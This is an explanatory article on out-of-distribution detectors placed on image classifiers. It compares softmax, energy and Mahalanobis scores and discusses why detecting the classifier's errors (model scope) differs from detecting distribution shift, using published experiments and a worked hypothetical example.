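# Out-of-distribution detectors placed on top of classifiers: why a separately trained detector can reject the wrong inputs

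## How a detector is placed in front of a classifier

An out-of-distribution detector works alongside a machine-learning classifier and rejects inputs that look unlike the classifier's training data. A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. The inputs it receives in use often differ from the training examples, although its designers usually assume they will be similar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier has no class for a selfie and no way to decline, so it labels the picture as a dish. With a detector, the system can refuse the picture or pass it to a person.

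The probability a classifier assigns to its answer is a poor safeguard if taken at face value. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They also found that this probability tends to be lower for misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs than for correctly classified ones. It can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when its value is misleading, and most detectors rely on such a ranking.

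The detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold that the designers fixed beforehand. If the score falls on the familiar side of the threshold, the system gives the classifier's answer; otherwise it rejects the input. In ODIN, the detector described in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), the original version of an image that passes goes through the unchanged network, which gives the same answer it would have given without the detector. The detector therefore cannot improve any single answer. It can only withhold wrong answers, at the risk of withholding right ones too.

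### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. Experiments usually use the matching test set as the source of ID inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any other distribution. Liang and colleagues define the detection problem using two distributions over images, one of which the network was trained on. Test images come from a mixture of both, and the detector has to tell which distribution each image came from. This definition does not involve the image's correct label or the classifier's answer.

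OOD covers two different situations. Under *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a class the classifier was never taught, like the selfie, so every label it can give is wrong. Under *covariate shift*, the input looks different but belongs to a known class, so the classifier may well label it correctly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on systems that find the runway in camera images during landing. Their paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as typical causes of covariate shift. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where $X$ stands for inputs and $Y$ for labels, covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$.

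Most research on OOD detection aims at semantic shift. Yang and colleagues consider detecting covariate shift controversial, because a good classifier is supposed to cope with changes of appearance. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where the designers may want the classifier to answer only on inputs that closely match the training data. But in practice a detector reduces each input to one number, and either kind of shift can make that number suspicious.

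A *post-hoc* detector is one that engineers add to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. One reason to use one, according to Yang and colleagues, is that retraining a system already in production can cost too much.

### Three scores

A neural classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw numbers for each input $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and answers with the class whose logit is largest. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

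$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The *maximum softmax probability*, the score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the largest of these numbers:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i \, p(i \mid x)$$

The detector rejects an input when this value is low.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the same logits and combine them differently. The *energy* of an input is

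$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, here equal to 1. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, and the detector rejects those whose energy is high.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. Suppose a three-class classifier produces logits of 9, 3 and 2 for one input and 6, 0 and −1 for another. The gaps are the same, so both inputs have a maximum softmax probability of 0.997, but their energies are about −9.0 and −6.0. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and an image from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

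Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is informative because ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data. This argument is incomplete because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss, so the loss does not determine the level by itself. The evidence for the score is mostly its performance in tests.

The third score comes from an earlier stage of the network. Before it computes logits, a network turns the input into a long list of numbers, its features, written $h(x)$ here. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, pass all the training images through the finished network and record their features. They then compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the features for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all classes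 together, which describes how widely features spread around their class means and in which directions. A new input gets the score

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

This score is the negative squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class mean, so higher values mean more familiar inputs. The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. An input can therefore be close to a class mean in Euclidean distance and still get a low score.

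"The Mahalanobis detector" can mean the plain distance or the much stronger version that Lee and colleagues recommend, which also adds a small perturbation to the input and combines scores from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data and a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the SVHN images, the plain distance 55% and the full version 96%.

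### AUROC and the 95% threshold

Researchers usually compare scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The proportion of OOD inputs in the test does not affect AUROC, and Hendrycks and Gimpel count this as a weakness when one group is far more common than the other.

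A working system still needs a threshold. Designers usually score a set of ID inputs and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. This step needs no OOD examples, which are hard to collect when the detector is meant to catch unforeseen inputs. Some detectors have other settings that do require OOD examples. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune theirs. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of OOD inputs that also pass, must still be measured. Papers call it "FPR at 95% TPR", for false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, with ID inputs as the positives.

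The same abbreviation can stand for different quantities in different papers, so it helps to check the definition before comparing figures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold so that the detector catches at least 95% of the anomalies, and its false positive rate is the share of *normal* inputs that the detector flags.

AUROC and the false acceptance rate can also rank scores differently, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, the energy score had a lower false acceptance rate than the maximum softmax probability (36% against 48%) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.910 against 0.919).

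A more basic problem with the 95% custom is that it ignores the classifier's errors. It rejects one ID input in twenty, whether or not the classifier would have got that input right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar threshold, which accepts 95% of the classifier's correct predictions, against one that maximises the geometric mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. Across 216 combinations of dataset, network, score and type of difficult input, the 95% threshold rejected fewer correct predictions, as expected from its design, but it accepted significantly more errors and did worse on measures that balance the two kinds of mistake.

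They advise designers who cannot predict what unusual inputs will arrive to tune the threshold on in-distribution (ID) data alone, treating the classifier's known errors on those data as the inputs to reject. Adding a broad mixture of other difficult inputs did not help, and under the geometric-mean criterion it made the threshold worse.

### How closely the detector is tied to the classifier

Some detectors have a model of their own. For instance, a detector can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images, and reject any image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Others estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution and reject the improbable ones. Neither method needs the classifier, or even the class labels. If engineers replace the classifier with a better one but keep the same detector and threshold, the system still rejects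 exactly the same inputs.

The scores described above depend more on the classifier, since they all use the outputs or features of a frozen one. Replacing the classifier changes the scores, even if the formula stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) further separates the maximum softmax probability and energy, which need only the classifier's output for the input at hand, from the Mahalanobis score, which also needs a pass over the training data to compute the means and covariance. These statistics must be recomputed after the classifier is updated, because they describe its old features. Detectors that use a frozen classifier are post-hoc, and so are detectors with their own model if they are added to a finished classifier, because neither kind changes the classifier.

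In joint training, the designers collect a set of outliers and train the classifier itself to treat them differently from ID inputs. The classifier may learn to spread its probability evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier, or it may get an extra class that means "reject". Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with a loss that lowers the energy of ID images and raises that of outliers. Fine-tuning reduced the energy score's average false acceptance rate over six OOD datasets from 33% to 3%. Yang and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on how well the outliers used in training match those that appear later.

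Training a detector jointly with the classifier does not by itself train it to detect the classifier's errors. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the detector shares every weight with the classifier, but the term added to the loss depends on an image's energy and whether the image is an outlier, not on whether the classifier gets it right.

### An invented example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs with the hypothetical composition below. The detector is perfect by the usual standard. It accepts every ID input and rejects every OOD input, so its AUROC is 1 and its false acceptance rate is zero.

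| Inputs | Number | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 700 | 665 | 35 | accepts all |
| Covariate-shifted | 200 | 120 | 80 | rejects all |
| New classes | 100 | 0 | 100 | rejects all |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 215 | rejects 300 |

Without the detector, the system answers every input and is right 78.5% of the time. With it, the system answers 700 inputs and is right on 665 of them, or 95%. This is an improvement, but the 95% covers only the inputs the system answered.

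Two other quantities compare the detector's rejections with the classifier's errors. *Error recall* is the share of the classifier's errors that the detector rejects, here 180 out of 215, or 84%. The detector accepts the other 35, which are all on ordinary ID inputs. *Rejection precision* is the share of rejected inputs that the classifier would have got wrong, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. The classifier would have labelled the other 120 correctly, such as photographs in odd light. Rejecting 300 inputs at random would give a precision of only about 21%, so the detector is a useful guide to error. Its shortfall does not come from a bad score or threshold, since it has no faults by the usual standard. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this standard should change, and that a detector should reject whatever lies outside the *model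 scope*, the set of inputs that the classifier answers correctly.

The customary threshold, which lets 95% of ID inputs pass, would make the results somewhat worse. Suppose the score still ranks every OOD input as more suspicious than every ID input. The system then rejects 35 ID inputs as well. The classifier also makes 35 errors on ID inputs, but these are not necessarily the same inputs. If the score is unrelated to correctness within the ID group, the classifier will have answered about 33 of the 35 rejected inputs correctly and about 2 incorrectly. Error recall rises only from 84% to 85%, while the number of right answers rejected rises from 120 to about 153 and rejection precision falls to 54%.

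## What a perfect distribution detector would miss

The perfect detector in the invented example rejected 120 inputs that the classifier would have got right and accepted 35 that it got wrong. Guérin and colleagues (AAAI 2023) simulated such a detector, which they call a runtime monitor, on real image datasets and measured both kinds of mistake. They argue that researchers used OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection because they believed a network has learned what its training data contain.

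### Two ideal monitors

Write $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer to an input $x$, and $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer. The model scope of $f$ is then

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. The ideal error monitor accepts everything in the model scope (0) and rejects everything else (1):

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

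The ideal OOD monitor has the same form, but the in-distribution domain $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ takes the place of the model scope:

$$m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the error monitor depends on the classifier, as its subscript $f$ indicates. If engineers replace the classifier with another network $f'$, the new network will classify a somewhat different set of inputs correctly. A monitor that was perfect for the old classifier will then reject some inputs that the new one gets right and accept some that it gets wrong. The ideal OOD monitor doesn't change as long as the training data are the same, because the in-distribution domain is also the same.

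According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the score that catches the most OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms does not depend on the classifier. It is the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$, the input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution.

Many practical detectors do read the classifier's outputs or features. Guérin and colleagues say that OOD detection and *out-of-model-scope detection*, their name for detecting the classifier's errors, are two ways of evaluating a monitor, not two kinds of monitor. Researchers can evaluate the same Mahalanobis score both ways, by comparing its rejections with labels that mark each input as ID or OOD, and then with labels that mark each of the classifier's answers as right or wrong.

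Some later papers use these terms differently. The detector paper *GradPCA* (2025) defines the in-distribution as the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly, so it uses the older term for something close to model scope. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output stage relies on. That definition does not include whether the answer is correct.

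### Where the training distribution ends

If a test input is labelled, we can check whether it lies in the model scope by comparing the classifier's answer with the label. We have no comparable check for whether it lies in the in-distribution domain. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and running a ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, on each version. Its accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images to 0.804 at a brightness factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4.

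Nothing in this series marks where the images stop being in-distribution. If factor 2 counts as OOD, a perfect detector rejects every image at that level, although the network classifies four out of five of them correctly. If it counts as ID, the detector accepts images on which the network errs three times as often as on the originals. The point at which the network starts to fail also varies between photographs. It classifies one cat correctly at all four levels but gets a frog wrong even in the original image.

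The table converts these accuracies into error recall and rejection precision. The calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes a test with 10,000 original images, of which the network misclassifies 630, and 10,000 brightened copies, all of which the perfect OOD detector rejects.

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Errors on 10,000 brightened images | Rejection precision | Error recall |
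|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 1,960 | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.552 | 4,480 | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.379 | 6,210 | 62% | 91% |

The detector's AUROC is 1 in every row, but it looks least useful for predicting errors where the change is mild, because the network still classifies most of those images correctly.

Guérin and colleagues consider a few ways to define OOD more precisely. For one ImageNet benchmark, its makers kept only the candidate images that two people had independently labelled OOD. But images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for the network, and the images on which two people agree may be the easy ones for a detector. Another option is to call a whole set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below some chosen level. This definition is unambiguous once someone has chosen the level, but it depends on the classifier and can't be applied to a single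 image, which is what a detector has to judge. A strict definition that counts images as in-distribution only if they lie within the region spanned by the training images is almost useless, because even ordinary test images fall outside that region, according to a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that Guérin and colleagues cite.

Model scope also has problems. Dario and colleagues call it purely theoretical, since determining it would require the correct answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues also wonder whether one dog photograph, at the highest brightness, should still count as a picture of a dog. This doubt affects model scope because nobody can judge the classifier's answer without knowing the right label. For most labelled test images, though, the definition gives a clear answer, which is enough for comparing monitors.

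### The simulated detector

The main experiment used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The test split of each supplied the ID inputs, and nine other sets supplied the OOD inputs:

- Three sets contained new classes. For CIFAR-10 these came from CIFAR-100, SVHN and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.
- Three sets were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images.
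- Three sets were copies altered by attack algorithms, which make barely perceptible changes in order to cause errors.

That makes 27 OOD sets. Guérin and colleagues tested each with two networks that Lee and colleagues had trained, a DenseNet and a ResNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector by filling in its decisions directly. They could then compare those decisions with the classifier's errors.

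With new classes, the median error recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Recall was even lower for the brightened, blurred and pixelated images and for the attacks. Rejection precision was necessarily 1 for new classes but dropped substantially for the other two groups. Guérin and colleagues conclude that very good OOD results can give designers a false sense of safety.

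For a perfect detector, both measures follow from simple bookkeeping. Let $n_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ be the numbers of inputs of each kind, and $a_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ the classifier's accuracy on them. Then

$$\text{error recall} = \frac{n_{\mathrm{OOD}}(1-a_{\mathrm{OOD}})}{n_{\mathrm{OOD}}(1-a_{\mathrm{OOD}}) + n_{\mathrm{ID}}(1-a_{\mathrm{ID}})}, \qquad \text{rejection precision} = 1-a_{\mathrm{OOD}}$$

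Guérin and colleagues do not give this formula, but it shows that error recall depends heavily on how many OOD inputs the test contains. Take the ResNet-34, with its 630 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and add inputs from new classes. With 10,000 of them, the perfect detector's error recall is 10,000 out of 10,630, or 94%. With 1,000 it is 1,000 out of 1,630, or 61%, and with 100 it is 14%. The classifier and the detector are the same in all three cases. Their median of just under 0.93 describes benchmarks with many OOD images. Where new classes are rare, a perfect OOD detector would miss most of the errors.

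In all three mixes, 6.3% of the answers that the system accepts are wrong, because the accepted inputs are always the same 10,000 test images. A perfect OOD detector brings the system back to its classifier's error rate on the test set, but no lower. If that rate is acceptable, the detector does all the designers need despite its low error recall. But the rate is probably too high for the safety-critical systems that Guérin and colleagues have in mind, and better OOD detection cannot reduce it.

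On harder tasks, the classifier makes more errors on ID images, all of which a perfect detector would miss. Dang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.73 on CIFAR-100 for both kinds of network, so with equal numbers of ID and new-class images a perfect detector would catch about 79% of the errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 81.79% for DeiT-B, a transformer network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That is about 9,100 errors on 50,000 ordinary images. The paper uses two OOD test sets, SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. If every OOD image counts as an error, a perfect detector would catch 84% of the errors with SSB-hard and 39% with NINCO, a difference due entirely to the sizes of the two sets.

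No one seems to have published an exact repetition of the simulation on current models. The original used small images and networks from 2018. Its figures for altered images may not hold for newer networks, because they depend on how well a network handles the alteration. A classifier that handled blur better, for example, would lower the perfect detector's rejection precision on blurred images. The result for new classes, however, holds for any classifier that makes mistakes on ID inputs, so a rerun would change only the numbers.

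### Which monitor looks best

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in the same 54 scenarios. Three were the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the plain Mahalanobis distance. Two more combined either softmax or energy with ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits. The last, Outside-the-Box by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, records the features of the training images, draws the smallest boxes that contain them, and rejects any input whose features fall outside the boxes.

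The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one monitor in each pair did consistently better than the other across the scenarios. They did this once for OOD detection and once for error detection, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearer for error detection. A designer who picked a monitor from an OOD leaderboard could therefore miss the one that catches errors best.

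The choice of thresholds weakens this comparison somewhat. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box needs a threshold, and the researchers used the one that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Finding it requires labels that a designer would not have for unforeseen inputs. When Dang and colleagues compared ways of tuning thresholds on the same three image collections, they got the best results by tuning on samples of the problem that the monitor would face in the test. Thresholds chosen with such labels therefore make the monitors look better than they would in practice. F1 was also erratic, and in 116 of their 864 early runs it led to a threshold that rejected every input. Outside-the-Box had no threshold to tune, which may explain some of its unusual profile. The perfect detector has no threshold either, so none of this affects it.

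More recently, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found the same disagreement without using thresholds. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, they ranked many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding misclassified ID images for both types of network. Other families of scores ranked highest for OOD images, and the best family depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data.

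Real detectors often mistake misclassified ID images for OOD images. Across the 56 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the average AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was only 0.68. This confusion lowers a detector's score on an OOD benchmark, but it can be useful in a working system because the detector rejects some ID errors that a perfect OOD detector would accept.

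### Fitting the monitor on correct answers

Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the classifier's training images, including the few that the classifier still gets wrong after training. The ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues argue that an error monitor should not learn to treat such images as safe, and propose fitting the monitor without them.

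They tested this on a simple version of Outside-the-Box. Average error recall over the 54 scenarios rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but very consistent gain ($p = 2.6 \times 10^{-9}$). Average rejection precision was 0.68 in both cases, though it fell consistently by an amount too small to show in the rounded averages ($p = 0.0016$).

With this change, the monitor misses about 23 of every 100 errors instead of 25. Guérin and colleagues say that it does this without discarding additional valid predictions, which slightly overstates the result. If precision stays at 0.68 while recall rises, the monitor must also reject more correct predictions, about one for every two extra errors it catches. The change is still worth making because it takes little work and doesn't require retraining the classifier. But the improvement is small compared with the variation in recall between scenarios, which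 had a standard deviation of 0.18.

Removing misclassified training images may help other monitors less than it helps box-based ones. The edges of a box depend on the most extreme training images, so a few odd ones can stretch it a long way. When Guérin and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 features in two dimensions, the misclassified images often lay far from the rest of their class, and the boxes became much tighter without them. A Mahalanobis score relies on means and a covariance matrix. Removing one image in 400 would probably change these little, though the researchers did not test this. Also, as *OpenMix* (2023) points out, training sets often contain few or no images that the finished network gets wrong, which leaves little to remove.

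Three of the four researchers used the method again in the 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues. Their network, YOLOv5-n, is a small object detector that draws a box around the runway. It made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic landing images. An OOD monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the ranges found in the training images, without using the network. An error monitor compared the network's internal features with those recorded for correct detections only.

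Each monitor caught about a fifth of the classifier's errors. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, and a calculation from the published figures shows that only 21% of the images it rejected were misclassified. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many errors. The error monitor rejected 11% of the images, and 38% of those were misclassified.

The error monitor did much worse on deliberately degraded images. With light random noise, the network failed on 32% of the images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected practically every image. The error monitor rejected 15% of the images, and only a quarter of those were errors, a smaller share than random rejection would give. One likely reason is that it uses the features behind the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to work with when the network misses the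 runway and draws no box.

Fitting a monitor to the model scope therefore does not guarantee that it will find errors, and Dario and colleagues now recommend using both monitors, with the OOD monitor first. They also add a third, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the conditions the system was designed for. On the ordinary images, the three together removed about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of all images, a rate that Dario and colleagues consider too high for a safety-critical system.

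## The same shifted images under a weaker and a stronger classifier

Changing the classifier changes which inputs fall within the model scope, even when the images stay the same. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured the size of this change by running several classifiers on the same sketches, cartoons and other altered images. Like Guérin and colleagues, they argue that a detector should reject the inputs its classifier gets wrong, but they used larger images and a wider range of classifiers.

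Each test input gets a label $z$, which is $+1$ if the input lies in the classifier's model scope and $-1$ if it does not. Inputs from new classes and misclassified in-distribution inputs get $-1$. The label of a covariate-shifted input depends on whether the classifier gets it right, so the same cartoon of a dog may be $+1$ for one classifier and $-1$ for another. A right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck, which is one reason to hesitate before accepting it, but the rule does not account for this.

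### Two conventions and the classifiers they assume

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with covariate-shifted inputs. Some want it to reject them all, and Averly and Chao cite *Generalized ODIN*, by Hsu and colleagues, as an example. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still uses this task, testing post-hoc detectors on shifted versions of ImageNet. The detectors did little better than chance when the shift was small, and most reached an AUROC of only about 0.75 when it was larger.

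Other researchers want the detector to accept all covariate-shifted inputs and reject only new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), which describes a detector built from several classifiers, agrees with Yang and colleagues that a classifier should cope with covariate-shifted inputs. Benchmarks that follow this convention are called "full-spectrum", and papers such as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still report results on them.

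The convention of rejecting all covariate-shifted inputs agrees with the labels $z$ if the classifier labels every ID input correctly and every covariate-shifted input incorrectly. Accepting them all agrees with $z$ if the classifier labels every input of both kinds correctly. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, so each convention gives some inputs the wrong label, and which inputs depends on the classifier.

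*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out that designers want classifiers that cope with covariate shift, but also want to know when a shift is present because it usually lowers accuracy. It proposes a metric for this trade-off. Model-specific labels also remove the trade-off on any single image, because the detector should accept the image if the classifier copes with it and reject it if not.

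### Six classifiers and twelve sets of unusual images

The ID inputs were ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Averly and Chao used six classifiers. Five were trained on ImageNet: ResNets of three depths, a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe, and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. The sixth was a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. Averly and Chao used it without training it on ImageNet.

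Four image sets supplied the covariate shift:

- ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 photographs that its makers collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet, about a decade later.
- ImageNet-S contains 50,000 sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in other forms, including cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and toys.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified with high confidence.

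Eight more sets supplied new classes. They ranged from house numbers and textures to ImageNet-like photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes.

Averly and Chao tested five post-hoc scores. Two were the maximum softmax probability and energy. The third, the maximum logit, is the largest logit before softmax. The fourth, ViM, starts from the energy score and lowers it when an image's features contain a large component that is unusual in the training data. The fifth, GradNorm, uses the size of certain gradients in the network's last layer. Averly and Chao left out ReAct, which Guérin and colleagues had included, because it clips the features. Clipping can change the classifier's answers, so the labels $z$ would change along with the detector.

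The term "in-distribution" applies loosely to CLIP because its training data were much more varied than ImageNet. Averly and Chao attribute most of CLIP's robustness to that variety. A cartoon is OOD relative to ImageNet, the reference set in this experiment, but it may resemble images in CLIP's training data.

### Rejecting every image in ImageNet-R

Averly and Chao first followed the convention that a detector should reject all covariate-shifted images. They used the maximum softmax probability, with a threshold that let 95% of ID images pass. The table shows their results on ImageNet-R. Its last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the number of right answers that a perfect detector would discard under this convention.

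| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Images the softmax detector accepts | Right answers a perfect detector discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 10,860 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 44.0% | 54.2% | 13,200 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% | 18,180 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.6% | 94.1% | 23,280 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% | 26,310 |

By the reject-all standard, the detector is much worse with CLIP than with the ordinary ResNet-50, wrongly accepting 92.3% of the images instead of 71.6%. But most of these acceptances are mistakes only by that standard. The largest CLIP model misclassifies 12.3% of ImageNet-R, so even if the detector accepted every misclassified image, at least 86.7% of the images it accepted would have the right label. The detector also accepts ImageNet-R images slightly less often than ordinary images, which it accepts 95% of the time.

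Improving the detector would make things worse for users of the largest model. A perfect detector would reject every shifted image, discarding 26,310 right answers to avoid 3,690 errors, a rejection precision of 12%. Rejecting the same images with the ordinary ResNet-50 would have a precision of 64%.

On the sketches and ImageNet-A, CLIP's ResNet-50 also gets more of the images right than the ordinary ResNet-50 does, and the softmax detector accepts more of them. But CLIP's ResNet-50 is less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, at 59.8% against 76.1%, and on ImageNetV2. A designer choosing between the two would need to know which images the system is likely to receive.

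Higher accuracy can go with a lower acceptance rate for shifted images, and it mostly does among the classifiers trained on ImageNet. From ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16, accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 33.1% to 44.0% while the share of images accepted falls from 84.5% to 54.2%. The acceptance rate therefore depends on how a classifier was trained as well as how accurate it is. But a detector that rejected every shifted image would still discard more correct answers with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-18, since the number discarded depends only on accuracy.

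### The invented example with a better classifier

The same thing happens in the invented example with 1,000 inputs if engineers replace the classifier. Suppose the new classifier gets 180 of the 200 covariate-shifted inputs right, instead of 120, and performs as before on the other 800. The perfect OOD detector still rejects the same 300 inputs.

| | Original classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
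| Right answers without a detector | 785 | 845 |
| Errors without a detector | 215 | 155 |
| Errors among the 300 rejected inputs | 180 | 120 |
| Right answers discarded | 120 | 180 |
| Rejection precision | 60% | 40% |
| Error recall | 84% | 77% |
| Right answers the system gives | 665 | 665 |

The stronger classifier gets 60 more images right, but the detector rejects all of them, so users gain nothing from the upgrade. An OOD test would not reveal the problem, because the detector's AUROC is still 1.

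With a detector that accepted every covariate-shifted input and rejected only new classes, the system would benefit from the better classifier. It would answer 900 inputs, 785 of them correctly with the original classifier and 845 with the better one, so its accuracy on those inputs would rise from 87% to 94%. On shifted inputs, the system would give wrong answers that the first detector would have withheld, 80 with the original classifier and 20 with the better one. A perfect detector for the labels $z$ would accept 785 inputs with the original classifier and 845 with the better one, and every accepted answer would be right.

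### Which score finds the errors

Averly and Chao compared five detection scores on misclassified in-distribution images, covariate-shifted images and images from new classes. No score was best on all three.

Maximum softmax probability was the best of the five methods at finding misclassified ID images for all six classifiers. Each threshold was set to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images. For ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability still accepted 62% of the misclassified images, while energy accepted 75% and GradNorm 90%.

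Softmax also did well on covariate-shifted images. At the same thresholds on ImageNet-R, it accepted 86% of ResNet-50's right answers and 34% of its errors. Energy rejected more of both, accepting 46% of the right answers and 4% of the errors. Averly and Chao summarise such results with the F1 score for recognising right answers, which was 0.70 for softmax and 0.60 for energy.

A designer might still prefer the energy score here if errors would do serious harm. About 86% of the ImageNet-R answers it accepts are right, against 59% for softmax, although it accepts far fewer answers. Some of the difference comes from the thresholds, because a stricter softmax threshold would also accept fewer errors and fewer right answers. The comparison on ID images is fairer because every score there accepts the same share of right answers.

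For new classes, the best score depended on the classifier and the images. With ResNet-50, ViM accepted 9% of the texture images, while softmax accepted 45%. But on photographs of places, ViM accepted 72% and softmax 49%. GradNorm was among the better scores with ResNet-50, but with ViT-B/16 it accepted more than 90% of the images in every new-class set.

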